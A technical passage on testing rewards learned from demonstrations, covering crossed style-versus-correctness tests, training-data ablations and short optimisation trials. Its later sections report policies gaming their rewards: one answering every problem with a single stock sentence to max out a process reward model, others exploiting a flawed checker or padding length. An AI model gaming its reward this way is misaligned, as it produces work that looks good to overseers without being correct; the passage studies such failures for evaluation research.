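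The test should also vary the severity of the errors, since a trace with several bad steps should score below a trace with one. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) damaged traces about factual claims to different degrees and checked whether existing measures of reasoning quality gave the more damaged traces lower scores. They used Somers' D, which is 1 if the scores always put the traces in the right order and 0 if they do no better than chance. A language model as judge stayed below 0.06, and the average across ROSCOE, an established family of measures, reached at most 0.10. Leaving ties aside, 0.10 means that the more damaged of two traces got the lower score about 55% of the time. Their own measure reached 0.24 to 0.29, or about 63%. Nobody appears to have run a graded test of this kind on a reward learned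 from demonstrations.

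## Scoring traces written in another model's style

Rewriting a trace changes its style but keeps its reasoning, and inserting an error does the opposite. Neither test directly shows which change affects the reward more when the two conflict, for example when a correct solution in an unfamiliar style is compared with a wrong one that reads like the expert's. To find out, the tester can score all four combinations of style and correctness for each problem. For the baker problem, with the policy's chatty style as the unfamiliar one, the four traces might look like this:

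| Version | Trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, teacher's style | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 48 − 36 = 12 left. 12 ÷ 4 = 3. | +3.35 |
| Wrong, teacher's style | 48 × 3/4 = 36 sold. 36 ÷ 4 = 9. | +1.56 |
| Right, chatty style | Okay, let's figure this out! The baker sells three quarters of the 48 rolls, so 36. That leaves 12, and 12 rolls fill 3 bags! | −2.54 |
| Wrong, chatty style | Okay, let's figure this out! The baker sells three quarters of the 48 rolls, so 36. And 36 rolls fill 9 bags! | −4.33 |

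### Computing the effects

Call the four scores a, b, c and d, from the top of the table to the bottom. The effect of style S, the effect of correctness C and their interaction I are

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-c)+(b-d)\right], \qquad C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-b)+(c-d)\right], \qquad I = (a-b)-(c-d).$$

S is the average gain in score from writing in the expert's style, and C is the average gain from being right. I is zero if an error lowers the score by the same amount in both styles. For the baker critic, S is 5.89, C is 1.79 and I is 0.

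The decisive comparison is c − b, the score of the right trace in the foreign style minus that of the wrong trace in the expert's style. It should be positive, but here it is −2.54 − 1.56 = −4.10. Expanding the definitions gives c − b = C − S for any four scores, even when correctness and style interact. The right foreign trace therefore scores higher exactly when correctness has a larger effect than style.

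The interaction still matters because C can hide a failure in one of the styles. Suppose a critic learned what errors look like only from corrupted expert traces. It gives correct and incorrect traces scores of 3 and 0 in the expert style, but −1 and −1 in the foreign style. Its correctness effect is 1.5 even though it can't tell right from wrong in the foreign style, and the interaction of 3 reveals this gap between the styles.

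The tester averages these figures over problems. It also helps to report the share of problems on which the correct foreign trace scores higher than the incorrect expert trace, since a few extreme scores can dominate an average. With 200 problems, that share is accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

### Which model's style to use

The critic in the example was trained on plenty of chatty text, because the policy wrote it, but a third model's style may be absent from its training data. A trace that neither the expert nor the policy would ever write adds nothing to the critic's training objective, so the objective doesn't constrain D on that trace. The score then depends on how the critic generalises, which can't be predicted from the density ratio. Anyone who plans to use the reward on a different model needs to know how the critic scores traces in a third model's style, preferably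 for several such models, since one of them might happen to write like the expert.

The foreign model also has to be recognisably different. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier given a chat answer from one of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) named the source 97.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the punctuation was removed and the words were shuffled, so much of the evidence is in the choice of words. It was 73.1% when every word was replaced by a placeholder, leaving only the Markdown formatting.

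Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy at identifying which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a text was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy at telling two different base models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% after both were fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues, where guessing gives 50%. A policy already trained on the expert's traces is therefore a poor source of text in a style different from the expert's.

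Reasoning traces can also identify the model that wrote them. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models. They sorted sentence openings, such as "wait, no" and "let me check", into seven kinds of move, including backtracking and drawing an inference. A classifier that used the pattern of moves and the typical phrases named the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. It often confused two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, assigning 41% of the first model's traces to the second and 29% of the second's to the first.

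### Sampling another model or restyling

Foreign traces sampled from another model are realistic, but they differ in more than style. The other model may use a different method, write at a different length and make different kinds of mistakes. Its right and wrong traces may also differ in style. When Lee and colleagues gave a predictor only the sequence of moves in a trace, not the content, it separated right from wrong traces for the same problem with an AUROC of 70%. Some of those moves are part of the reasoning, but a reward for style could still get a positive C from sampled traces.

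The errors also differ, since wrong expert traces will usually contain inserted errors while wrong traces sampled from the other model contain natural ones. A reward that detects one kind better would then show an interaction that has nothing to do with style. The simplest fix is to sample only correct traces from the other model and insert the same error in both styles. The tester should also match the traces on length and method as far as possible. To confirm that the correct traces are sound, the tester can use problems like the synthetic grade-school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), where a program can check the steps as well as the answer.

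Restyling avoids most of these differences. The tester takes a correct expert trace, inserts an error in a copy, and has a language model rewrite both in the other model's style. The main risk is that the rewriter changes the reasoning. It may correct the inserted error, so the tester has to check that this error is still there and that no new ones have appeared. The rewriter also adds its own stylistic habits. Having it rewrite the expert-style traces too, as in the double rewrite of *RATE*, would largely cancel the effect of these habits.

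Whether a model can still detect the source of a restyled trace depends on its training data. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, classifiers trained on paraphrases still identified the source of 91.4% of paraphrased chat answers. A critic usually hasn't been trained on paraphrases, so it may miss marks that remain in the text. To test whether restyling hides the source from the critic, the tester should train the checking classifier on original traces only.

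Neither sampling nor restyling isolates style well enough to rely on alone. If sampling gives a much larger style effect than restyling, the difference probably comes from the traces' solution method, length or quality, unless the restyling changed too little of the style.

### RM-Bench

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the crossed design to test reward models. These models had learned from preferences between responses, so the results don't directly concern rewards learned from demonstrations. For mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled solutions from GPT-4o until they had a right and a wrong one for the same problem. GPT-4o then produced two more versions of each, one without Markdown formatting and one summarized. Chat and safety questions make up the rest of the benchmark.

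The right response and the wrong response each come in three styles, which gives nine pairings. Easy accuracy is the share of pairs the reward model ranks correctly when the right response has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the share when the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the share when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The table shows four of the nearly 40 models.

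| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the best average but did slightly worse than guessing on Hard pairs. On Hard pairs in mathematics it was right only 28.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

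The models in the last two rows have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM favours elaborate responses, while SOLAR does better when the right response is plainer. SOLAR's Hard accuracy is the highest among the top 20 models, but part of it comes from a preference for plain text. A high Hard score is therefore convincing only if the Easy score is at least as high.

Average accuracy can hide a preference for style. A critic that, like the baker's, responds more to style than to errors would score 100% on Easy and Normal pairs and 0% on Hard ones if it favoured elaborate text. Its average would be 67%, higher than BTRM's. Recent work still reports averages. *RightDiff* (2026), which trains reward models to judge responses by the differences that matter, averages RM-Bench accuracy over the difficulty levels in each domain.

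Attempts to remove style bias can change the scores without improving the judgement. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods consistently raised Hard accuracy and lowered Easy accuracy. This is expected in the crossed design, because the right response leads by C + S on an Easy pair and by C − S on a Hard pair. Reducing S alone therefore improves Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy, and improving both requires a larger C.

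The styles in RM-Bench differ in length as well as formatting. Correct math solutions average 720 tokens with Markdown, 500 without it and 319 as summaries, so removing the formatting also shortened the text by almost a third. A summary may also leave out steps that the argument needs. For a reward on reasoning traces, that would change the reasoning itself, so a tester who borrows this design should keep every step.

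There is some evidence that the benchmark predicts how well policies perform after training. Across four reward models and several tasks, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the performance of policies trained against those models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark without crossed styles. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically significant.

Nobody appears to have published a crossed test of a reward learned from expert traces. Fanconi and colleagues' main experiments with R-AIRL don't include one, although their rewards improve reranking for traces from a model with a different backbone. Their critic trains on right and wrong traces from both the expert and the policy, so a test with the policy's style would partly repeat its training. A third model's style would be a harder test, and 200 problems would need only 800 scores.

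### Process reward models and long exploratory traces

Reasoning models now write long traces in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and return to earlier steps, then give a short, orderly solution. Most process reward models learned from orderly solutions. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how such reward models handle the exploratory part. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on 1,000 problems. The scores for the two sources overlapped heavily on the exploratory traces and less on the final solutions. Zou, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model struggles with exploratory text.

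The overlap doesn't support that conclusion. If two sources reason equally well, a good reward should give them overlapping scores, and a clear separation could even mean that the reward is responding to style. A useful comparison would split each source's traces by correctness, as the crossed design does.

Their other experiment is better evidence. They used process reward models to pick the 1,000 best of 59,000 exploratory traces, each with its final solution, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the selection. The figures are the fine-tuned model's accuracies on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

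| How the training traces were chosen | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7 | 68.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 13.3 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| The same model, final solutions only | 36.7 | 77.8 |
| By people | 33.3 | 78.8 |

Math-Shepherd chose slightly worse than random, so its scores on this kind of text are close to useless for choosing training data. The larger Qwen model did nearly as well as people. Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the unfamiliar format, because scoring only the final solutions gave better results. But the improvement was one more AIME problem out of 30 and four more MATH500 problems out of 500, which could easily be noise. The difference between the reward models is much larger than the effect of the format. Also, traces that make good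 training data aren't necessarily the most correct.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that rewards derived from a policy's own probabilities after preference training also lost up to 7% accuracy on responses written by a different model. It also cites a fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Random words damage the content as well as the style, so part of that fall may be justified.

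### Judges that prefer text like their own

Language models prompted to act as judges often favour their own answers. These judges aren't learned rewards in the sense used here, but many critics are trained from the same kinds of model and could inherit the preference. Research on judges also shows that a crossed comparison can easily go wrong.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested LLM judges on problems with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own MATH500 answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. This is the key comparison for separating style from correctness, with the judge in the expert's place. The result isn't clear evidence of bias, however, because the judge couldn't solve these problems itself and may simply be unable to recognise the right answer.

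In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers 30% of its vote on average, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B, judging replies to general requests, gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the results they re-examined stayed statistically significant with the control.

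The remaining preference may not be for style, because a judge may choose its own wrong answer when it would make the same mistake again. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models accept more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resemble their own, but their measure of resemblance doesn't separate shared wording from shared errors. Restyling would separate them, since the same error can be written in the judge's style or another model's.

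Differences in quality can also distort the comparison. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four model families judge one another's responses. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, and found a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mostly because Qwen's responses were better. They then compared judges on the same responses, measuring how much more support a family got from its own judge than from the other three. On this measure, both Qwen and Yi had a bias of 7.6 points.

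The same correction would work for sampled traces. A tester could train one reward on the teacher's traces and another on the chatty model's, then measure how much higher each scores traces from its own source. Suppose the true effect of style is 5.89 points for both, and better quality adds one point to the teacher's traces. The measured gaps will be 6.89 and 4.89, which average to 5.89. This assumes that the two rewards give quality the same weight and use the same scale, which may not hold. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, one judge scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. Dividing each reward's gap by its own correctness effect would help.

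Familiarity may explain much of the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A reward based on how probable the expert would find a trace could have a stronger form of the same bias.

### Unfamiliar but valid methods

Sampled foreign traces sometimes solve the problem with a method the experts never use. In the baker problem, a trace could take the shortcut through the remaining quarter, "1/4 left. 48 ÷ 4 = 12. 12 ÷ 4 = 3." This differs from the teacher's solution in reasoning as well as style. If the reward penalizes a valid method as a mistake, restyling the trace won't correct the error, because the error is about the reasoning.

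This can happen in at least two ways. With a density-ratio reward, if 10% of expert traces and 30% of policy traces use the shortcut, even a perfect use of it changes the score by log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 points. Process reward models can have the problem for a different reason. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) suggests that a model trained on a weak model's solutions may give low scores to steps from which that weak model couldn't reach the answer. Such a score would be an accurate estimate of the weak model's chances but a wrong assessment of the step itself.

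The tester can measure this by writing the shortcut in the teacher's style, once correctly and once with an error such as "48 ÷ 4 = 16. 16 ÷ 4 = 4." If the correct shortcut scores below a wrong solution by the usual method, the reward will teach a policy to avoid valid reasoning. If it scores above every wrong version but below the correct usual solution, the reward favors the usual method. That may be harmless or even useful, since experts sometimes avoid a method for good reason, for example because it works only for convenient numbers. People who know the field should decide whether to accept this.

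## Changing what the reward is trained on

The tests so far change the traces but not the reward. A tester who can retrain the critic can also change its training data and compare the resulting rewards. If removing a clue to who wrote each trace changes how the critic ranks traces, the original critic was using that clue. Researchers call this an ablation.

Comparing the versions in an ablation still requires one of the earlier measures, such as correlation with correctness, and each version must be trained separately. Changing the training data also tends to change more than one thing, so the tester has to consider what else the critic gained or lost.

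### Taking both sides from related models

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) described the problem for chat assistants, where a critic can tell demonstrations from the policy's replies by format or choice of verbs. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations, then train the critic to tell the fine-tuned model's replies from the initial model's, so the critic never trains on the demonstrations themselves. Because the two models are closely related, their replies contain fewer signs of authorship.

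They tested this on prompts that call for harmless replies. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, and the policy was GPT-2, a much weaker model. They used each reward to choose one of N replies from the fine-tuned model, then used a separate public reward model to judge whether the chosen reply was better than the fine-tuned model's default reply. The last three columns show how often the chosen reply was judged better for different values of N.

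| Bad examples | Good examples | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model's replies | GPT-4's demonstrations | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuned model's replies | GPT-4's demonstrations | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Initial model's replies | Fine-tuned model's replies | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Replies people rejected | Replies people preferred | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The replies selected by the rewards trained on demonstrations got worse as the number of candidates grew. With 50 candidates, the first reward's selections averaged 1.33 on the judging model's scale, below both the demonstrations (1.70) and the fine-tuned model's replies without any selection (1.79). So this reward gave high scores to a feature that the selected replies shared with GPT-4's writing but that didn't make GPT-4's replies good. Replacing the demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's replies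 raised the win rate from 19.3% to 80.5%, higher than with a reward trained on human preferences.

The second row is the worst, as the density ratio would suggest, because fine-tuning had narrowed the gap in quality between the two sides.

Authorship may not explain the whole difference, because the successful critic had also trained on replies from the model whose replies it later ranked. That training could help no matter who wrote the replies on the other side of the comparison. The task was also harmless chat, which has no reasoning steps that could be incorrect.

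For reasoning traces, the remedy could do much less. Suppose fine-tuning the baker policy raises the share of its traces in the teacher's style from 5% to 90%, but raises its accuracy only from 60% to 70%. The optimal critic's reward is now the log ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the initial model's. Matching the teacher's style adds 5.14 to a trace's reward, while being correct adds 0.44. The critic no longer rewards marks of authorship that fine-tuning can't copy, but it still rewards the teacher's style. This reward might be adequate for ranking the fine-tuned model's own traces, since 90% of them are in the same style, but it would be a poor choice for ranking traces from other sources.

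### Counting the policy's right answers as good examples

R-AIRL keeps the expert traces and changes the labels. In the 2025 version, Fanconi and colleagues labelled expert traces as good and policy traces as bad, regardless of their answers. They also used the damaged traces described earlier, from both sources, as bad examples. The 2026 version counts a policy trace as good if its final answer matches the expert's, a rule they call answer agreement, and still counts damaged expert traces as bad.

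The baker example shows how these choices affect style. Suppose the critic can't check arithmetic and responds only to style, and, for simplicity, that the teacher's answers are always right. The training data has equal numbers of expert and policy traces. Where the table mentions damaged traces, the data also includes one damaged copy of each expert trace.

| Training data | Points for the teacher's style |
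|---|---|
| Expert traces good, policy traces bad | 5.89 |
| The same, plus damaged expert traces as bad | 2.94 |
| Answer agreement | 3.40 |
| Answer agreement, plus damaged expert traces as bad | −0.36 |

With 100 traces from each source, labeling by answer agreement gives 98 good and 2 bad traces in the teacher's style, and 62 good and 38 bad in the chatty style, so style still predicts the label. The damaged copies add 95 bad traces in the teacher's style and 5 in the chatty style. The totals are then 98 good and 97 bad in the teacher's style, and 62 good and 43 bad in the chatty style. Style now barely predicts the label, so the critic can learn much about a trace's label only from its content.

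A critic that can check arithmetic gains more from answer agreement. Every correct trace is now a good example and every incorrect trace is a bad one, so the optimal critic checks correctness, and style adds nothing to its score.

### The ablation on Qwen2.5-3B

Fanconi and colleagues tested the changes on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training data | Correlation with correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
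| Expert traces good, policy traces bad | 0.18 | 62% |
| With answer agreement | 0.47 | 77% |
| With answer agreement and corruptions | 0.54 | up to 85% |

With the full set of corruptions, the reward's correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is expected from the calculation above, because style loses its remaining value for telling good traces from bad when damaged traces in the expert's style count as bad.

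Answer agreement accounts for most of the improvement, contributing 0.29 of the 0.36 gain in correlation and 15 of the 23 points gained in AUROC. The original reward's correlation with correctness was 0.18 (first row), so correctness accounted for about 3% of its variance. This is good evidence that a critic trained only to separate expert from policy traces responds mostly to things other than correctness, at least with this model and dataset.

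It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from hiding the author, because answer agreement both makes authorship a weaker clue and gives the critic new information about which of the policy's traces are right. A control that labels a random 60% of the policy's traces as good could separate the two effects. In the baker example, this reduces the style effect to the same 3.40 points without adding any information about correctness. If the correlation with correctness then stayed near 0.18, the gain would have come from the new information.

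The new labels raised the calibration error from 8% to between 22% and 34%. One possible cause is the changed mix of labels. Under answer agreement alone, 80% of the training traces in the baker example are good, but only 60% of the policy's traces are right, so an uncertain critic would give probabilities that are too high. This wouldn't change the ranking if every logit were too high by the same amount.

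Corruptions without answer agreement are probably not enough to make the reward measure correctness, judging by the 2025 version. They did help training, raising Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 31% to 49%. But the reward for Qwen2.5-3B correlated only weakly with correctness (0.14 to 0.18). For Llama3.2-3B, the reward that gave more weight to later tokens correlated equally with correctness and with a strict format check (0.38 each).

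### How close answer agreement is to a checker

On GSM8K, answer agreement provides nearly the same information as a checker, because the human solutions end in the answers that a checker would use. Fanconi and colleagues list R-AIRL among the methods that use only demonstrations, which is true of its data, although those demonstrations include the correct answers.

The accuracy of the trained policies is consistent with this interpretation. The table compares policies trained against the 2026 sparse reward with those trained against a true checker and those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

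| Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, sparse | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

R-AIRL comes within about three points of the checker for all three models. In the 2025 version, which didn't use answer agreement, the gap was 17 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 24 for Llama3.1-8B. That version also used dense rewards, so the labels aren't the only difference between the two versions.

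It is a little surprising that the sparse reward for Qwen2.5-7B did so well in training when its AUROC on held-out problems was only 70%. The critic may have learned the answers to the training problems, since it trained on labelled attempts at them. It could then have worked almost like an answer checker during training while remaining mediocre on new problems. Measuring its AUROC on the training problems would test this.

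Free-form tasks offer no such match, because two good research plans can reach different conclusions and two good essays can have almost nothing in common. A language model could judge whether the policy's conclusion is equivalent to the expert's, but its errors and biases would then affect the labels. Without any match, the designer is left with the setup in the first row of the ablation, which has an AUROC of 62%, plus any improvement from corruptions.

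Like any check on answers, answer agreement also counts a trace as a good example when it reaches the expert's answer through flawed reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and MedReason, a lucky guess counts too.

Fanconi and colleagues also used correct answers to choose among saved checkpoints, which they compared by accuracy on validation problems. An adversarial critic keeps changing during training, so the choice of stopping point can matter a lot. A user without a checker might have to choose by the reward instead, and could easily stop at a worse point.

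### Limiting the critic's inputs

Another way to remove a clue is to keep it out of the critic's input. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do this with PARED, a method for chat assistants. Its critic receives eight numbers instead of the text of a reply: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a fixed language model, five proportions that describe the topic, and the length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products separates the expert's replies from the policy's. It has only 44 coefficients besides the constant, so a person can inspect what the reward depends on.

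GPT-5.1 had written separate demonstrations for adults and children, and that inspection showed that the critics for both audiences gave higher scores to longer replies. The length terms alone give a reply of 1,480 tokens about 2.4 points more than one of 574 tokens with the adult critic, and 2.0 more with the child critic. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the critics and trained a fine-tuned policy against them, its average reply grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Its replies then outscored the expert's in about 92% of comparisons. Refitting the critics to the policy's recent replies during training kept the average length near 648 tokens.

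They also trained policies with length removed from the critic's inputs. The table shows the policies' win rates against the original model, as judged by a language model.

| Starting point | Critic | With length | Without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Frozen | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Original model | Refitted | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | Refitted | 85.8% | 84.6% |

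Removing length helped in three of the four cases, by as much as 25.6 points, so those rewards had depended on length in a way that hurt the policy. Refitting made up for this only when training started from the fine-tuned model. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores may also depend on style and length, which could explain part of these differences.

PARED's reward can't respond to a mark of authorship that none of its features captures. For the same reason, it can't detect an invalid step unless one of its features captures the error. Length and topic don't indicate whether 48 − 36 is 12, so a version for reasoning would need something like a judge's count of invalid steps. It would then detect errors only about as well as that judge.

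It is also unclear how much the demonstrations add to the evaluator's scores in PARED. Wiliński and colleagues trained policies directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a critic. This did about as well as PARED when training started from the original Qwen2.5-3B (72.4% against 72.1%), worse when it started from the fine-tuned version (73.8% against 85.8%), and better when it started from a fine-tuned Gemma model (75.9% against 61.8%).

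A critic that recognises expert replies well may still be of little use for choosing among a model's replies. PARED's critics separated held-out expert replies from those of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 83% for adults and 91% for children. But when the critics picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B replies, their pick beat a random one in only 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 replies were too similar for any choice to help much.

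### Leaving correctness to a checker

Damani and colleagues avoid asking the critic about correctness at all. A checker decides whether an output is right, and the critic scores only how human it looks. The reward is the product of the two:

$$R(y) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ is correct}\,] \times D(y).$$

A wrong output gets zero reward, however well it imitates the experts. Since the critic's score matters only for model outputs that pass the checker, the critic can train on just those outputs and the human examples. If the human examples are also correct, the critic can't use correctness to tell the two groups apart, so it learns only how human-like an output is.

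In the baker example, such a critic gives 0.95 to a right trace in the expert's style, 0.05 to a right trace in the chatty style, and 0 to both wrong traces. A right trace in the chatty style now scores above a wrong one in the expert's style, the comparison the original reward got wrong.

If the reward used the critic's logit instead of its probability, the correct chatty trace would get −2.94 while wrong traces still got 0, so a chatty policy would earn more reward by answering incorrectly. Damani and colleagues chose the probability partly because it can't be negative. It is also bounded, which limits how much one extreme score can disturb training.

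The bug-fixing experiment works as an ablation of the reward's two parts, the checker and the critic. Without the checker, accuracy did not improve, as described earlier. Without the critic, accuracy was about as high as with both parts, but the policy rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. The checker therefore made the programs correct, and the critic kept the edits small.

The critic can also help when the checker is faulty. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, a policy trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the flaw. Adding the critic raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the policy rarely exploited the flaw. Solutions that exploit a checker differ from the demonstrations, so here rewarding the experts' way of working pushed the policy towards correct solutions.

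Story writing has no checker, so a language model compared each story with a human one instead. According to a stronger judge, the share of wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. The quality signal came from a judge, with the biases that judges have, and the critic again supplied only human likeness. The critic was given short summaries of the stories. Wiliński and colleagues note in their comparison of the two methods that when the critic was given the full text, it exploited length and training became unstable.

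## Short trial runs of optimisation against the reward

The tests so far score existing traces or ones a tester has written. Training a policy on the reward produces new traces, mostly of the kind that scores highest. The baker critic ranks the policy's original traces well only because so few of them are in the teacher's style. Writing every trace in that style would raise the policy's average reward by 0.95 × 5.89 = 5.59 points, while getting every answer right would raise it by only 0.40 × 1.79 = 0.72.

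Training also turns up rare traces that a static test would probably miss. Suppose one trace in 10,000 hits a fault in the reward and gets a very high score. A static test with 16 traces for each of 200 problems has a 27% chance of including at least one such trace. A training run of 100 steps with 128 traces per step has a 72% chance of producing at least one, and training then makes similar traces more likely. Briefly training a policy on the reward, using problems where a program can measure accuracy, is therefore the direct way to find such faults.

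### How to run a trial

1. Choose verifiable problems that the policy solves roughly a third to two thirds of the time, and set 500 of them aside for measurement.
2. Fix the settings in advance, including the rule for combining step scores, the maximum number of steps and the stopping rule. If the critic will keep learning in the full run, it should keep learning here too.
3. Train the policy on the other problems, with the learned reward as the only reward.
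4. Every ten steps, sample traces for the 500 held-out problems and record their average reward, accuracy, length and layout.
5. Repeat the run with a true checker as the reward and everything else the same.
6. Stop if the reward is still rising and accuracy has been clearly below its best value for two measurements in a row.
7. Save the final traces, and put them through the rewriting and error-insertion tests.

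The checker's verdicts in step 4 must not influence any part of the run, including the reward, the critic's labels and the choice of checkpoint. Using R-AIRL's answer agreement would break this rule, and a trial that uses it provides little evidence about a field where answers can't be matched.

With 500 problems and accuracy near 50%, two measurements can differ by about 6 points by chance, so a smaller difference shouldn't trigger the stopping rule. Flat accuracy while the reward climbs is a bad sign only if the checker run shows that accuracy could have risen. If the critic is learning during the run, its scores at step 10 and step 100 are on different scales. Scoring both sets of traces with a saved copy of the first critic makes the scores comparable.

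### Two runs that went wrong

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems. The reward came from the process reward model Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B in one run and from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the other. Neither reward model learned from demonstrations.

With the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

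The scoring rule explains the second result. A trace's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so every further step is another chance to make a mistake. This discourages padding, but it also makes a trace with no mathematical statements the safest. A tester can check for this problem without training a model, by scoring the opening sentence of a solution on its own.

The Skywork result is harder to interpret because the problems were so difficult. AIME has 30 problems, so 3% to 4% is about one problem. Fanconi and colleagues also tried AIME with a larger policy, Qwen3-4B, and got between 2% and 4% with supervised fine-tuning and with every version of R-AIRL. Accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect reward, and a run with a true checker would have shown whether it did. The Skywork run does show that the policy could raise its reward greatly without getting more answers right.

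### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the policy had learned from the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its traces on the 2025 AIME problems, which it hadn't trained on. The original policy's traces averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the trained policy's rephrased traces 0.472. They attribute the part of the gain that rephrasing removed to style:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} = 43\%.$$

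This is a good use of a rewriting test because it examines the traces that optimisation produced. But the 43% is uncertain because Tiwari and colleagues rephrased only the trained policy's traces, and rephrasing could also change the original policy's scores. If it lowers those scores by 0.05, then 0.05 of the 0.169 drop is a general effect of rephrasing, and the share due to style is 30%. If it raises them by 0.05, the share is 55%.

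The other 57% of the gain doesn't measure better reasoning either. Rephrasing barely changes the length of a derivation, the number of formulas or the choice of an impressive-looking method, and the policy could have learned to score well through any of these. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's traces as elaborate but flawed. Some of the surviving gain may come from steps that are valid but don't lead to the answer. Very little of it can come from right answers, because accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

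In PRM-BiasBench, rephrasing lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average, but those static tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model may have been sensitive to wording all along, so the results don't establish that training exposed a weakness the static tests had missed. Rephrasing the original policy's traces and scoring them with the smaller model would settle both this question and the first one.

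### R-AIRL's training curves

R-AIRL's training curves are the best evidence of this kind for a reward learned from demonstrations. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, Fanconi and colleagues plot the learned reward, the critic's accuracy at telling good traces from bad, and the policy's accuracy on held-out problems. The reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in the policy's accuracy, and this happened more often when the critic scored more tokens. They also warn that a fall in the critic's accuracy towards 50% isn't necessarily a good sign. It can mean either that the policy has become as good as the expert or that the critic has stopped working, and only the accuracy of the answers can distinguish the two.

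The final results differ most on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with the sparse reward, 78.8% with the interval reward and 38.4% with the dense one. Even the 38.4% may overstate how well the dense reward works, because it comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

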